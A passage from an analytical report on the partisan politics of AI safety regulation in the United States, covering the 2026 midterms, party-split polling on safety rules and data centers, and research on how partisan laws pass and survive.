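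Any cause whose Republican supporters run in close seats loses some of them in a Democratic wave, and the next wave may reverse this. Five defeats are also too few to show that supporting safety rules hurt these Republicans, who might have lost by more without Public First's help.

The AI industry's attempt to stay on good terms with both parties suffered because its best-known donors gave far more money outside the AI networks' Democratic arms than through them. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Andreessen and Horowitz contributed $116 million, mainly to Republicans, and that the Brockmans gave $50 million, primarily to Republican campaigns. Think Big's support for some Democrats could do little to change the impression that the industry favored Republicans.

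Democrats used the AI industry's money as an argument against Republicans. *Big Tech goes down with GOP*, by McHugh, Sutton and colleagues, quotes Representative Greg Casar as saying that Republicans lost partly because they were "bought and paid for by AI billionaires". This is a strong party cue to Democratic voters, but it concerns the industry's money and power more than catastrophic risk, so a Democrat can agree with Casar and have no opinion about testing models for biological weapons risks.

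The parties did not divide completely. Donalds came out for state AI regulation after Leading the Future had spent $2 million on him. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the group's top beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails. The House Democrats' AI commission includes Foushee, whom Public First supported, and Josh Gottheimer, whom Think Big endorsed. Democrats will therefore start the new Congress with allies of both networks in influential positions.

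After the election, Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, said that anyone serious about regulating AI needed a broad coalition to get 60 votes in the Senate. Public First supported Republicans to build such a coalition. The populists' plan to make AI a strong issue for Democrats might win more elections but still leave a bill short of 60 votes.

### Did AI decide any races?

In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. The Blaze (2026), a conservative outlet, cites Kovacevich's observation that the subject ranked 19th among issues in a New York Times/Siena survey. The Cato Institute (2026), which favors light regulation, reports that less than 1 percent of voters in an October Times/Siena poll named it the most important issue in their vote for Congress. It ranked 10th out of 11 in a Gallup poll.

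These findings are compatible. Voters in an exit poll that covers each subject separately can call the cost of living, corruption, health care and AI all major factors, while a poll on the most important issue counts only each voter's first choice. Cato notes that AI came last among several factors in NBC's own polling, behind the cost of living and corruption. So AI mattered to many voters, but few voted mainly because of it.

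The rankings may understate the effect of data centers, because a voter who blames them for a higher electricity bill may well answer "the economy". The 56 percent figure is a poor measure of support for safety rules, because the question combined AI with data centers. Cato also found that people who called the subject a major factor were more likely to vote Democratic. AI may have moved some of them toward Democrats, or Democrats may have been more willing to count AI among their complaints about a Republican government.

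Factors other than AI are enough to explain the Democratic victory. The president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and The Straits Times' *US midterms* reports that voters were angry about the cost of living and the war in Iran. Democrats gained across the country, including in places where AI was not a leading campaign issue.

The strongest argument that AI changed a result comes from South Carolina's Senate race. Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her opponent "Data Center Darline," won a state that Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024. But Andrews also campaigned on protecting children online and keeping phones out of schools, and Graham already seemed to be in trouble when Leading the Future's allies began spending on her. Democrats also won Senate seats in Texas and Mississippi that day, so the South Carolina upset doesn't need a special explanation.

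Rutinel made his work on AI laws central to his campaign in Colorado's 8th District, a swing seat. His victory shows that a candidate can campaign on AI regulation and win a competitive seat, though he might also have won with a different message.

A better test would compare Democrats who ran against AI companies with similar Democrats who did not. Kovacevich tried something like this for governors and found that Democrats who did not support data center bans did better than those who did. He has an interest in that conclusion, and the comparison is hard to interpret because the two groups ran in different states against different opponents. McHugh and colleagues name five winning Democratic candidates for governor who had supported a moratorium in some form, including Amy Acton in Ohio. Neither his comparison nor their list is enough to show whether the position gained or lost votes.

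### Votes against data centers

The results were much clearer when voters considered data centers alone. They sided against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures across ten states, by an average margin of 49 points according to a Fortune headline. The only exception was Harwood, North Dakota. That margin is about three votes to one, which would be difficult to reach in most places without support from voters in both parties.

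The total combines different kinds of measures. Some imposed bans or moratoriums, while others dealt with zoning or required new projects to get approval. Cato counts 21 of the successful measures in Ohio. The measures were on the ballot in places where data centers were already an issue, so the results are not a representative sample of national opinion.

None of the data center votes asked whether AI developers should publish safety plans, hire auditors or report dangerous incidents. People had reasons to oppose a data center, such as its demand for water and electricity, that would apply even if the AI running there were perfectly safe. Someone who fears losing control of AI might vote the same way in the hope of slowing it down, but the results don't show which reasons voters had.

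Politicians often linked data centers with AI safety. Carson said Graham's defeat showed that supporting data centers "can't help you", and presented the election as a success for AI safety. In his victory speech, Jon Ossoff, the Democratic senator from Georgia, accused technology executives of building bunkers even as they warned that their own products risked human extinction. His accusation was much closer to the safety advocates' argument than most of the campaign had been.

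The alliance has limits for both sides. Anthropic, Public First's largest donor, funds much of the campaign for safety rules, but it needs data centers to train its models, so a national ban would hurt it. A legislator who wants to satisfy voters angry about electricity bills can support a local moratorium without taking any position on frontier models. Local control also appeals to people who oppose regulating the industry. Cato thinks communities should be free to reject data centers but objects to state laws on AI safety and model development.

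## What voters and local officials think, by party

Opinion surveys show more than the data center votes did about what people think of safety rules for AI developers. Majorities in both parties want more regulation of AI and want it to stay under human control. Democrats and Republicans disagree much more about whether to trust the officials who would regulate it.

### Concern about AI since 2021

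The longest polling series by party comes from the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan organization funded mainly by the Pew Charitable Trusts. Pew asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. In 2021, a smaller share of Democrats (31 percent) than of Republicans were more concerned than excited. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports that the shares were nearly equal by June 2025, at 51 percent of Democrats and 50 percent of Republicans, in a survey of 5,023 adults. Pew counts independents who lean toward a party as members of it.

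Between 2023 and 2025, concern about AI fell from 59 to 50 percent among Republicans and rose from 46 to 51 percent among Democrats, leaving the parties nearly level. The national figure hardly changed, which hid both shifts. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports a national figure of 52 percent in June 2026, broken down by age but not by party.

The changes after 2023 fit the idea that people worry less about a new technology when their own party is in power, but Democrats' concern grew by 15 points between 2021 and 2023, while Biden was president. The release of ChatGPT during those two years is a more likely cause of that increase.

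Pew's question is also a poor measure of concern about catastrophe, because someone worried about homework or customer service could give the same answer as someone worried about extinction. In a more direct Politico poll in September 2026, 63 percent of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, according to *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026).

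By the fall of 2026, Democrats seemed to be more worried than Republicans. A poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, found that 64 percent of adults thought AI was developing too fast. About three-quarters of Democrats thought so, compared with about half of Republicans, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Pew had asked a different question, so this poll does not prove that the parties' levels of concern had separated again.

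### A daily survey of support for AI development

*Support for AI Development* (Jones, 2026) describes a survey that can show when the parties changed places more precisely than annual polls can. Since April 18, 2024, an automated system has recruited 11 new American adults every day and asked how far they agree with the statement "I support further development of artificial intelligence". Jones, a sociologist at Stony Brook University, pays for the survey himself. By the end of May 2026 he had answers from 8,551 people, which he scored from −3 (strongest disagreement) to +3 (strongest agreement).

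Average Republican support passed average Democratic support in December 2024 and stayed higher. Trump had won the election a month earlier but had not yet taken office, so his policies as president cannot have caused the initial change. Jones suggests people may support a powerful technology more when their party is about to control the government. He also mentions that Elon Musk's growing association with AI may have worried Democrats and that AI's commercial success may have appealed to Republicans. His data cannot separate these explanations.

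Support in the whole sample then began to fall. Jones dates the turning point to about April 18, 2025, with a standard error of 19 days. Average support fell from 0.99, roughly "somewhat agree", in the first 30 days of the survey to 0.46 in the last 30. Respondents explaining their answers increasingly mentioned water or electricity. The Republican lead over Democrats therefore did not mean that the country, or even Republicans, had become enthusiastic about AI.

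The survey's respondents are volunteers on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and they do not perfectly represent the country. The survey reaches only eleven people a day, or about 330 a month, so the monthly averages for each party are rough. Responses to the statement also do not measure support for safety rules, because a person can want AI development to continue and still want the government to test the results.

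### Trust in the government and in AI companies

Opinion about the government changed more sharply. In 2024, 70 percent of Republicans and 54 percent of Democrats had little or no confidence in the U.S. government to regulate AI effectively. In February 2026, Democrats were the more doubtful party, at 74 percent compared with 61 percent of Republicans, according to the Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026).

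The reversal had probably happened by March 2025, two months after Trump took office. In a survey of 3,605 adults that month, Anderson and Bishop found that 54 percent of Republicans and 36 percent of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. The question was worded differently, so the two sets of numbers are not directly comparable. In the same survey, 54 percent of Democrats and a third of Republicans trusted the European Union to regulate AI. Democrats trusted Europe's regulators more than their own country's, so they had not lost faith in AI regulation in general.

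This is strong evidence that people judge regulators partly by party, but weak evidence about which rules they want. A Democrat who wanted strict safety tests in 2024 could want the same tests in 2026 but have no confidence that Trump's officials would run them properly.

Trust in companies also became partisan, even though elections do not change who runs them. In 2024, Democrats and Republicans were almost equally doubtful that American companies would develop AI responsibly. By February 2026, 65 percent of Democrats and 53 percent of Republicans had little or no confidence that they would, according to a survey of 5,119 adults in *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026).

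The Axios Harris Poll 100, an annual ranking of well-known companies by reputation, shows the same trend. The Washington Times (2026) reported in May that OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. In the same poll, 35 percent of Democrats and 44 percent of Republicans said their opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year, so the newspaper exaggerated when it added that Democrats had almost no favorable view of AI companies.

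Anthropic first appeared in the ranking in 2026, in 15th place, with a gap of only 1 point between the parties, even though Trump had called it a "radical left" company that February. Many respondents may not have heard about the dispute, or may not have cared. But most of the other AI companies in the poll had become more popular with Republicans than with Democrats, and Trump's attack may have prevented Anthropic from gaining a similar advantage. There is no way to tell without an earlier score for Anthropic.

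Neither party had a clear advantage on AI by the fall of 2026. The AP-NORC poll found that few Americans thought either party had one, even though 67 percent disapproved of Trump's handling of the issue. *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*, published two weeks earlier by Rasmussen Reports, a pollster popular with conservatives, found that Democrats had a significant advantage among voters. Both results could be right if most people saw little difference between the parties and most of the rest preferred Democrats.

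### Support for particular rules

Republicans and Democrats agree much more when asked about safety rules. The AI Policy Institute, which favors regulation, commissioned a June 10–11, 2026, poll of 1,007 likely voters on whether the government should create a "formal review process" for the most advanced models before their wide release. Such a review would be stricter than the voluntary tests Trump had ordered the week before. According to the Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*, 64 percent of Republicans and 76 percent of Democrats still supported it.

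*Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party* (Cawley, 2026) gives more results from the institute's report. Seventy-two percent of each party supported mandatory safety tests before release, and 84 percent of Democrats and 83 percent of Republicans agreed with a proposal not to build AI until people could control it. Large majorities of both parties also wanted a guaranteed off switch and wanted Congress to deal with loss of control.

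The institute had an interest in these results, and almost anyone would agree that a dangerous machine should have an off switch. The party comparisons are also imprecise. The poll's margin of error was 4.2 points for the whole sample. If each party had about 370 respondents, the margin would be about 7 points for either party and 10 for the difference between them. The 12-point gap on formal review is therefore probably real, but the 5-point gap on an off switch could easily be chance.

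Pollsters with less at stake also found that majorities in both parties favored regulation, though with wider gaps between the parties. *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* describes a survey of 1,330 adult citizens that the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center commissioned in February and March 2026. In it, 77 percent of Democrats and 53 percent of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. The Republican figure is stronger evidence of support for regulation, because those respondents were criticizing a government their own party ran, while some of the Democrats may have just been criticizing Trump.

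The University of Georgia interviewed 1,000 likely Georgia voters in October for the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026). The poll found that 82 percent of Democrats and 61 percent of Republicans wanted the government to do more to regulate AI instead of leaving companies to regulate themselves. A Fox News poll in May, run jointly by a Democratic and a Republican firm, found that 83 percent of Democratic voters and 77 percent of Republicans put protecting the public interest first.

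| What respondents said in 2026 | Pollster | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Require safety tests before release | AI Policy Institute | 72% | 72% | 0 |
| Do not build AI until people can control it | AI Policy Institute | 84% | 83% | 1 |
| Put protecting the public interest first | Fox News | 83% | 77% | 6 |
| Create a formal review of advanced models | AI Policy Institute | 76% | 64% | 12 |
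| Government should do more to regulate AI (Georgia) | The Atlanta Journal-Constitution | 82% | 61% | 21 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center | 77% | 53% | 24 |
| Oppose more data centers (Georgia) | The Atlanta Journal-Constitution | 79% | 47% | 32 |
| Kamala Harris would have regulated AI better than Trump | Annenberg Public Policy Center | 73% | 8% | 65 |

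The samples and wording differ, so small differences between rows mean little, but the overall pattern is clear. The gaps between the parties are smallest on questions about what AI developers should have to do, larger on questions about the government's role, and largest on the question that names two politicians. In Georgia, data centers also divided the parties more than AI regulation did, although campaigners often treat opposition to data centers as the issue that unites left and right.

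Annenberg presents the last row as good news because the 65-point gap on AI regulation was the narrowest of the eight issues it tested. The gaps on immigration, inflation and the economy were 75 or 76 points. AI also had the largest share of people, 24 percent, who thought Harris and Trump would have done about the same. Voters were therefore somewhat less partisan about AI than about older issues. But the gap on AI is still very large, and it looks narrow mainly because Americans are even more divided on the other issues.

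Gallup also found majorities for government regulation and independent expert testing in 2025. It did the research with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that was founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and wants the United States to stay ahead of China in technology. When respondents had to choose, 80 percent wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development.

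### When safety might mean losing to China

When pollsters mentioned competition with China, the answers depended on how they described the downside of slowing down. In December 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reported that 8 in 10 voters in a Fox News poll preferred a careful approach that managed the risks, while 2 in 10 preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Nine months later, respondents to the Politico poll were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down, and perhaps fall behind, to reduce the danger. Trump's voters were especially likely to consider keeping the lead a high priority.

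Events between the two polls may have changed some minds, but the wording probably matters more. Politico's question made people accept that China might win if they chose caution, and Fox's did not. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* also stated that risk in an April 2026 survey, and a majority still chose stricter rules, though Republicans were clearly more reluctant. So politicians can move Republican voters by arguing that safety rules would hand the future to China, even when those voters agree about the danger.

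In a May 2026 Fox News poll, 6 in 10 Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries, while 6 in 10 Republicans wanted it to act alone. An international agreement on superintelligence could therefore meet more Republican opposition than a domestic law with the same safety tests.

### Local officials in 2022 and 2023

Elected officials may think differently from voters, partly because they expect to have to deal with the details of a law. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* reports two surveys of officials elected in counties, cities and townships with more than 1,000 residents. CivicPulse, a nonprofit that surveys officials for researchers, surveyed 524 of them in spring 2022 and a separate sample of 504 a year later.

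ChatGPT came out between the two surveys. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 43 to 68 percent among Republican officials and from 75 to 84 percent among Democrats. The gap between the parties halved from 32 points to 16. The overall increase was statistically significant, but the difference between the two parties' increases was not, so part of the narrowing could be chance.

Democratic and Republican officials expected mostly similar effects from AI. After adjusting for age, education and other differences, the researchers found a significant party difference on only two of the effects they asked about, physical health and quality of life, where Republicans were slightly more pessimistic. The parties differed on nearly every policy, but the size of the difference varied widely. On a five-point scale, Democrats were about 1.7 points more favorable to a universal basic income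 and 1.3 points more favorable to higher corporate taxes. The difference was about 0.6 points on rules to make sure that AI systems in use are "safe, robust, and fair", and there was no significant difference on stricter data privacy rules.

The officials divided most over taxes and welfare, on which their parties had disagreed for decades. Jacobson and colleagues similarly found that in state legislatures, the choice of policy tool could bring party loyalties into a debate about AI. This pattern is mildly encouraging for safety advocates, although the question about safe systems also included fairness, which some Republicans may have disliked more than safety.

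These surveys are now mainly of historical interest. The second ended months before Biden signed his executive order, and well before Trump attacked Anthropic or asked Congress to override state laws. In 2023 the researchers could reasonably see signs that the parties were converging. The gaps of 21 and 24 points among voters in 2026 suggest that this did not continue, though voters are a different group and the pollsters asked different questions.

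### From general agreement to a named bill

Poll questions about safety tests leave out most of what people argue about when Congress considers a bill, usually including who would run the tests, what they would cost and which state laws the bill would replace. Someone can support mandatory tests and, without contradiction, oppose the FRONTIER Act because it would block stronger state rules, or because it would let a commerce secretary from the other party suspend a model's release.

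Distrust of the people in office can be enough to divide voters who agree on a policy. A Democrat and a Republican might both want AI systems tested before release. In 2024 the Republican might still have opposed a bill that gave Biden's officials control of the tests, and in 2026 the Democrat might have opposed the same bill under Trump. A poll that asked only about the tests would show them agreeing in both years.

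A name can also work as a party cue, as "Common Core" did in Louisiana. Voters who like the idea of safety plans might react the same way to "the Biden rules" or "the law Anthropic wants". Annenberg's question about Harris and Trump can't show whether they would, because people could say which politician would do better without thinking about AI.

Most voters also do not care enough about AI to vote against a legislator who ignores their views on it, since very few made it their first concern in the midterm elections. A Republican who votes against a popular testing bill may lose few votes, but if he defies the president, he may face a well-funded opponent in his next primary.

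To measure how much a party cue changes support for safety rules, researchers would have to describe the same rule to everyone and randomly vary who they say supports it. One group might hear that Trump wants independent audits of frontier models, another that Democratic leaders do, and a third no name at all. None of the polls described here did this, so they cannot show how many people would change their minds about a safety law after hearing which party supported it.

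In *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, an experiment registered in August 2026, Wang (2026) planned to ask some of 600 to 800 participants to think about their economic group, others about their cultural group, and the rest about neither. All would then divide $100 among organizations that deal with different effects of AI and answer questions about inequality, job retraining, national security and discrimination. The results may help explain why AI divides people, but the design includes no party endorsements and no question about safety rules for frontier models.

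## Whether party division makes safety policy harder to pass or keep

Majorities of voters in both parties favor safety tests for advanced AI, but a law also has to get through a legislature and outlast the majority that passed it. Research on Congress partly supports the worry that partisan coding makes safety policy harder to pass or keep, but it also suggests that a party-line vote does not reliably predict how long a law will last.

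### Passing a law when the parties disagree

Frances Lee, a political scientist who studies Congress, argues in *Dividers, not uniters* (2008) that presidents tend to push the parties apart on the issues they champion. A president leads a party, so its members benefit when his proposals succeed, while members of the other party gain little and may lose. Lee tested this on Senate votes from 1981 to 2004. Presidents might choose subjects that already divide the parties, so she controlled for the content of each issue and analyzed votes on ideologically divisive issues separately. The parties were still consistently further apart on items from the president's agenda.

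Her finding supports the safety advocates who regret that Biden took up their cause in 2023. Trump's effect on his own party was less consistent. Republican senators abandoned the ban on state AI laws while he was publicly silent about it. After he endorsed preemption, enough Republicans still opposed it to help keep it out of the defense bill.

A wider gap between the parties matters because Congress rarely passes laws with only one party's votes. *Non-Party Government* (Curry and Lee 2019) examined votes on laws enacted from 1973 to 2016. In every Congress of that period, more than 71 percent of the minority party's House members, on average, voted for the bills that became law. For landmark laws the average was 66 percent. The parties moved much further apart over those years, but minority-party support for enacted laws showed no clear trend.

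Those averages leave out bills that failed. If every bill that divided the parties failed, the ones that passed would all look bipartisan. Curry and Lee therefore also tracked 254 priorities that majority parties set between 1985 and 2016. The majority got nothing it wanted on 124 of them, some of what it wanted on 80, and most of what it wanted on 50.

Only ten of the 254, or 4 percent, were pure party victories, meaning that the majority got most of what it wanted even though most of the minority voted no in both chambers and none of the minority's elected leaders supported the law. The ten included the Affordable Care Act (Barack Obama's health insurance law) and the Dodd-Frank financial rules. Nine passed when one party held the House, the Senate and the presidency. The tenth was a set of budget rules that did not need a president's signature.

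The record of party-line lawmaking suggests that Democrats would struggle to pass an AI safety law alone in 2027 or 2028, while Trump is president. Each party has passed large laws alone since 2016, including the Republican tax laws of 2017 and 2025 and the Democratic climate law of 2022. But these laws passed through budget reconciliation when one party held the presidency and both chambers of Congress, and a duty to publish a safety plan would probably not qualify for that procedure.

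Party division did not necessarily cause the 124 failures. Some majorities could not agree among themselves, and others faced a hostile president or a Senate with different priorities. Curry and Lee found that majorities usually succeed by giving the minority something it wants, as Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan tried to do in the FRONTIER Act. Partisan coding would do the most damage by making legislators afraid to accept such an offer.

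### Keeping a law after power changes hands

In *After Enactment*, Berry, Burden and Howell (2010) tracked every federal domestic program established between 1971 and 2003 and found that Congress often ended or restructured them. A Congress was most likely to restructure, end or cut a program when its party makeup differed substantially from that of the Congress that had created the program.

Research suggests that party also affects whether laws are repealed. In *Congress in Reverse*, Ragusa and Birkhead studied why Congress repeals some laws and not others. In an earlier article for the LSE (2015), they reported that partisan factors had the greatest overall effect on repeal, and that tax laws were among the most likely to be repealed. *Undoing Past Policies*, Ragusa's forecast for the Congress that began in 2025, adds that unified government alone only weakly predicts repeal. A majority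 is most likely to repeal laws if it is united and has just returned from a long time out of power, as Republicans had after the 1994 election. The risk of repeal is highest in a law's first ten years and then drops sharply.

Most attempts to repeal a law fail. Ragusa and Birkhead classified 60 years of bills into five types and found that bills to repeal a law were the least likely to pass either chamber. Ragusa gives three reasons. Sponsors of a new law can add provisions to win the votes they need, but a simple repeal only restores the old policy. People and companies that benefit from a law fight to keep it. The party that passed it also defends it, because the law has become part of the party's reputation.

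Partisan coding may also help safety laws survive, which complicates the case against it. If voters come to see AI safety as a Democratic achievement, Republicans will have more reason to attack it, but Democrats will also have more reason to protect it. Protecting a law takes fewer votes than repealing it, since a determined minority can usually block a bill in the Senate.

In *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, Maltzman and Shipan (2008) studied how long significant federal laws kept their original form. They found that laws written by diverse coalitions were less durable than those written by strong, unified ones. A unified coalition can write the policy it prefers and protect it from later change, while a mixed coalition is more likely to produce a compromise that its members want to reopen.

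"Less durable" here means that Congress amended the law sooner, and an amendment can strengthen a law as well as weaken it. A frontier safety law passed by a Democratic Congress and signed by Trump would be the kind that Congress tends to revise soon. Early revision might be an advantage when the technology changes within months. The finding is also consistent with the research on repeals, because unity helps a coalition write a lasting law, but the law is at greater risk of repeal once that coalition loses power.

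AI safety laws would lack one of the protections Ragusa describes, because publishing a safety plan doesn't give anyone a direct benefit such as a check or medical treatment. The benefit is a lower chance of disaster, which everyone shares and no one can see, while the costs fall on a few rich companies that already employ lobbyists. Auditors would have a stake in keeping the Illinois law, as would developers that already comply and want their rivals to do so too, but these groups are small. But the current state laws cost large developers so little that they may not fight hard for repeal.

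### The climate credits and the Affordable Care Act

The Inflation Reduction Act is an example from outside AI of a party-line law that the other party later cut back but did not fully repeal. Democrats passed it in August 2022 without a Republican vote in either chamber. It offered tax credits for electric cars, wind and solar power, batteries and other clean energy. Republicans cut those credits in July 2025, in the tax and spending law from which the Senate had removed the ban on state AI laws. Credits for buying electric cars ended that September. To keep their credits, new wind and solar projects had to start construction within a year of the law's signing or be running by the end of 2027. Republicans kept most of the support for nuclear power and batteries.

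Ragusa had expected the clean energy credits to have a good chance of surviving. Companies stood to lose billions of dollars, many of the subsidized projects were in Republican districts, and 18 House Republicans had asked their leaders not to repeal energy credits "prematurely". However, all but two House Republicans voted for the bill that cut the credits. The bill also contained Trump's tax cuts, which the savings on clean energy helped pay for.

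No Republican voted for the Affordable Care Act on final passage in 2010. Republicans held more than fifty symbolic votes against it over the next six years, according to Ragusa and Birkhead. They still failed to repeal most of it in 2017, when they controlled Congress and the presidency, though later that year they reduced the penalty for going without insurance to zero. By 2017 millions of people had coverage through the law, and states had built budgets around its expansion of Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes. Ragusa lists six Republican-leaning states that have expanded Medicaid since 2020. In 2025 Republicans imposed work requirements on many people covered by the expansion but left the expansion in place.

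The health law probably lasted because it had more beneficiaries and more time to acquire them, as is usually argued, but chance and procedure also mattered. In 2017 Republicans had 52 senators, and the last repeal bill failed 49–51 because three of them voted against it. In 2025 they had 53 senators, three of whom voted against the tax and spending bill, and Vice President Vance broke the 50–50 tie. One more Republican senator might have been enough to pass the 2017 bill, and Republicans would have had to change the 2025 bill if they had held one seat fewer.

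A third law helps separate the effect of party from the effect of subsidies. Biden signed the CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidizes American semiconductor factories, a week before he signed the climate law. Ragusa describes virtually all Republicans as opposing both laws, but 17 Republican senators voted for CHIPS. Trump asked Congress to get rid of the act in March 2025. Congress instead increased the act's tax credit for chip factories in the same law that cut the climate credits. Republican votes in 2022 may have helped protect the act, but many Republicans also saw chips as a matter of national security, which is probably why they voted for it.

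A federal AI safety law would be harder to repeal than the climate tax credits. Congress can cut a tax credit through reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate. Repealing a duty to hire auditors or report incidents would normally take 60 votes, as passing one would. But a hostile majority could still cut the budget of the agency in charge, and a hostile president could appoint someone who would not enforce the law. Opponents would not need to repeal a law that expires after a few years, as the June draft of the federal AI bill would have.

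### The eight cases compared

| Case | Outcome | Party split | Legal instrument | Industry position | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction after FTX, 2022–23 | Lawmakers questioned NIST's plans to fund AI safety research | None | Letter from a House committee's leaders | Divided | The AI Safety Institute went ahead |
| SB 1047, 2024 | Legislature passed it, governor vetoed it | Most Democrats for, few Republicans | State bill | Mostly opposed | Never took effect |
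| Biden order, 2023 | Large developers had to report on safety | Republican leaders opposed | Executive order | Divided | Reporting ended within 15 months, but testing continued |
| Blocking state laws, 2025–26 | Congress declined, and Trump issued an order | Democrats against, Republicans divided | Federal bills, then an executive order | Mostly in favor | Trump's order remained, and so did most state laws |
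| State safety laws, 2025–26 | Three passed, Utah's bill failed | Democrats for, Republicans divided | State statutes | Leading developers mostly accepted them, trade groups objected | All three still on the books |
| Anthropic, 2025–26 | Federal penalties, then a voluntary accord | Administration hostile, conservatives divided | Procurement powers, then a voluntary accord | Six companies signed the accord | Courts split on the penalties, and the accord has no legal force |
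| FRONTIER Act, 2026 | No House vote by early December | Sponsors from both parties, later divided over state laws | Federal bill | Wanted uniform national rules | Not yet law |
| Midterm elections, 2026 | Democrats won both chambers | Both AI networks supported both parties | None | Divided between the networks | The new House sits until January 2029 |

Industry opposition best explains the defeat of SB 1047, and Newsom would probably have vetoed it even without a party split. The split may have mattered after the veto, because six more Republican votes in the Assembly would have given the legislature enough votes to override it, but California legislators have not overridden a governor in more than four decades. Industry pressure on a Democratic governor also explains why New York's RAISE Act became weaker after it passed with many Republican votes.

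Biden's use of an executive order mattered more than party division in the loss of his reporting duties, because Trump could not have ended them alone if they had been in a statute. Party division still contributed by giving Trump a reason to end them and by making a statute harder to pass in 2023, when Republicans controlled the House. But Congress had not passed a frontier safety law in the earlier, more cooperative years either. Without the division, Biden would probably still have used an order, but the next president might have kept the reporting duties, as Biden kept Trump's 2020 order on the government's own use of AI.

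In the fight over state laws, by contrast, party division protected safety policy. Senate Democrats were united against the ban on state AI laws, so four Republican defectors could defeat it. Seven Democrats in the California Assembly had voted with the industry on SB 1047. If a similar share of Senate Democrats had supported the ban, Cruz could have lost several more Republicans and still won. The Democrats' unity was partly partisan, since the ban was part of a Trump bill that they all opposed. A less partisan Senate might have overridden the state laws that safety advocates now rely on.

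Utah's bill is the best evidence that party division can make safety laws harder to pass. Utah could well have passed a frontier safety law in 2026 if a Republican president had not pressured the state's Republican legislators. In the three states that did pass laws, lighter duties and the leading developers' acceptance explain more than party does, although Democratic control explains why the bills reached a final vote. If Republican leaders elsewhere had felt free to act, another state or two might have passed a law, but most Democratic states have not passed one either.

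In the FRONTIER Act talks, industry and safety groups would have disagreed about whether states could go further than Congress even if the parties had agreed. The change of party control delayed a deal but may produce a stronger one. Without that change, the July bill would have had a better chance of advancing in December, though Congress would still have had little time.

None of the other three cases directly created or ended a safety law. Partisanship made little difference to the reaction after FTX, because the criticism came from both sides. Without the political quarrel, Anthropic would probably still have lost its Pentagon contract, but Trump would have had less reason to ban Claude across the government. With a less partisan electorate, some of the Republicans whom the pro-safety network supported in the midterms might not have lost.

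These judgments are rough because the eight cases involve many of the same people and each affected later ones. Nobody can know how the Utah session would have gone without the White House memo. But the cases show that party division can hurt a safety bill in one legislature and protect a safety law in another.

### The dispute among safety advocates

Safety advocates who want to keep the support of both parties often point to climate change. In 2008 both presidential candidates, Barack Obama and John McCain, supported a cap on greenhouse gas emissions. The House passed one in 2009 with eight Republican votes, but the Senate never voted on it. Congress took another 13 years to pass a climate law on the scale of the Inflation Reduction Act, and the next Republican majority cut it back.

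On this account, fossil fuel companies spent decades making climate policy look left-wing, and environmentalists helped them by linking it to other left-wing causes. AI safety is vulnerable to the same treatment because its main proposals, such as regulating companies and cooperating with other countries, already sound left-wing to many conservatives. Some advocates therefore want their colleagues to stop campaigning publicly on unrelated subjects, recruit Republican champions and give conservatives their own reasons to care about AI safety. Others would keep AI safety out of the news so that members of Congress can make deals quietly. Lee's research gives some support to the quieter approach, since a visible fight gives each party a reason to want the other to fail.

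These advocates most fear that one party will oppose AI safety as part of its identity. That party would sometimes hold the presidency and could then stop enforcing the laws its rivals had passed. If advanced AI is as dangerous as they believe, a few years without enforcement could be disastrous.

Other advocates think one party's commitment is more useful than mild approval from both. A committed party supplies votes, staff for government agencies and a reason to spend time on the subject, while politicians can easily praise a neutral issue and ignore it. Egan's finding that parties give priority to the issues they own supports this view, as does the period from 2017 to 2022, when the parties worked together on AI but Congress put no binding safety duties on frontier developers. These advocates can also read the climate record differently, arguing that without a committed Democratic Party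 there would have been no credits to cut in 2025, and that companies used the credits to build factories and power plants in the meantime.

Some on the left add that safety advocates' wariness of progressives made them too trusting of AI companies. Their critics answer that many progressives wouldn't spend political effort on frontier models, because they care more about deepfakes and jobs than about extinction or think the technology is overhyped. This is true of only part of the left. Bernie Sanders wants a permanent ban on superintelligence, but many of the Democrats who won in November had campaigned on data centers.

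The comparison with climate change also leaves out industry's part in the deadlock. The Senate unanimously approved the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer after the chemical industry had accepted limits and could develop substitutes. Limits on fossil fuels, however, threatened the main product of some of the world's largest companies. AI safety could follow either example. Developers can tolerate publishing their safety plans, which is one reason state laws requiring it have passed. A rule that stopped them from releasing their best models would threaten their business much as a carbon limit threatens an oil company's, even if both parties started out neutral.

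Some advocates expect AI to become partisan whatever they do, as it grows more important to voters. If they are right, the best strategy is to pass bipartisan laws before that happens.

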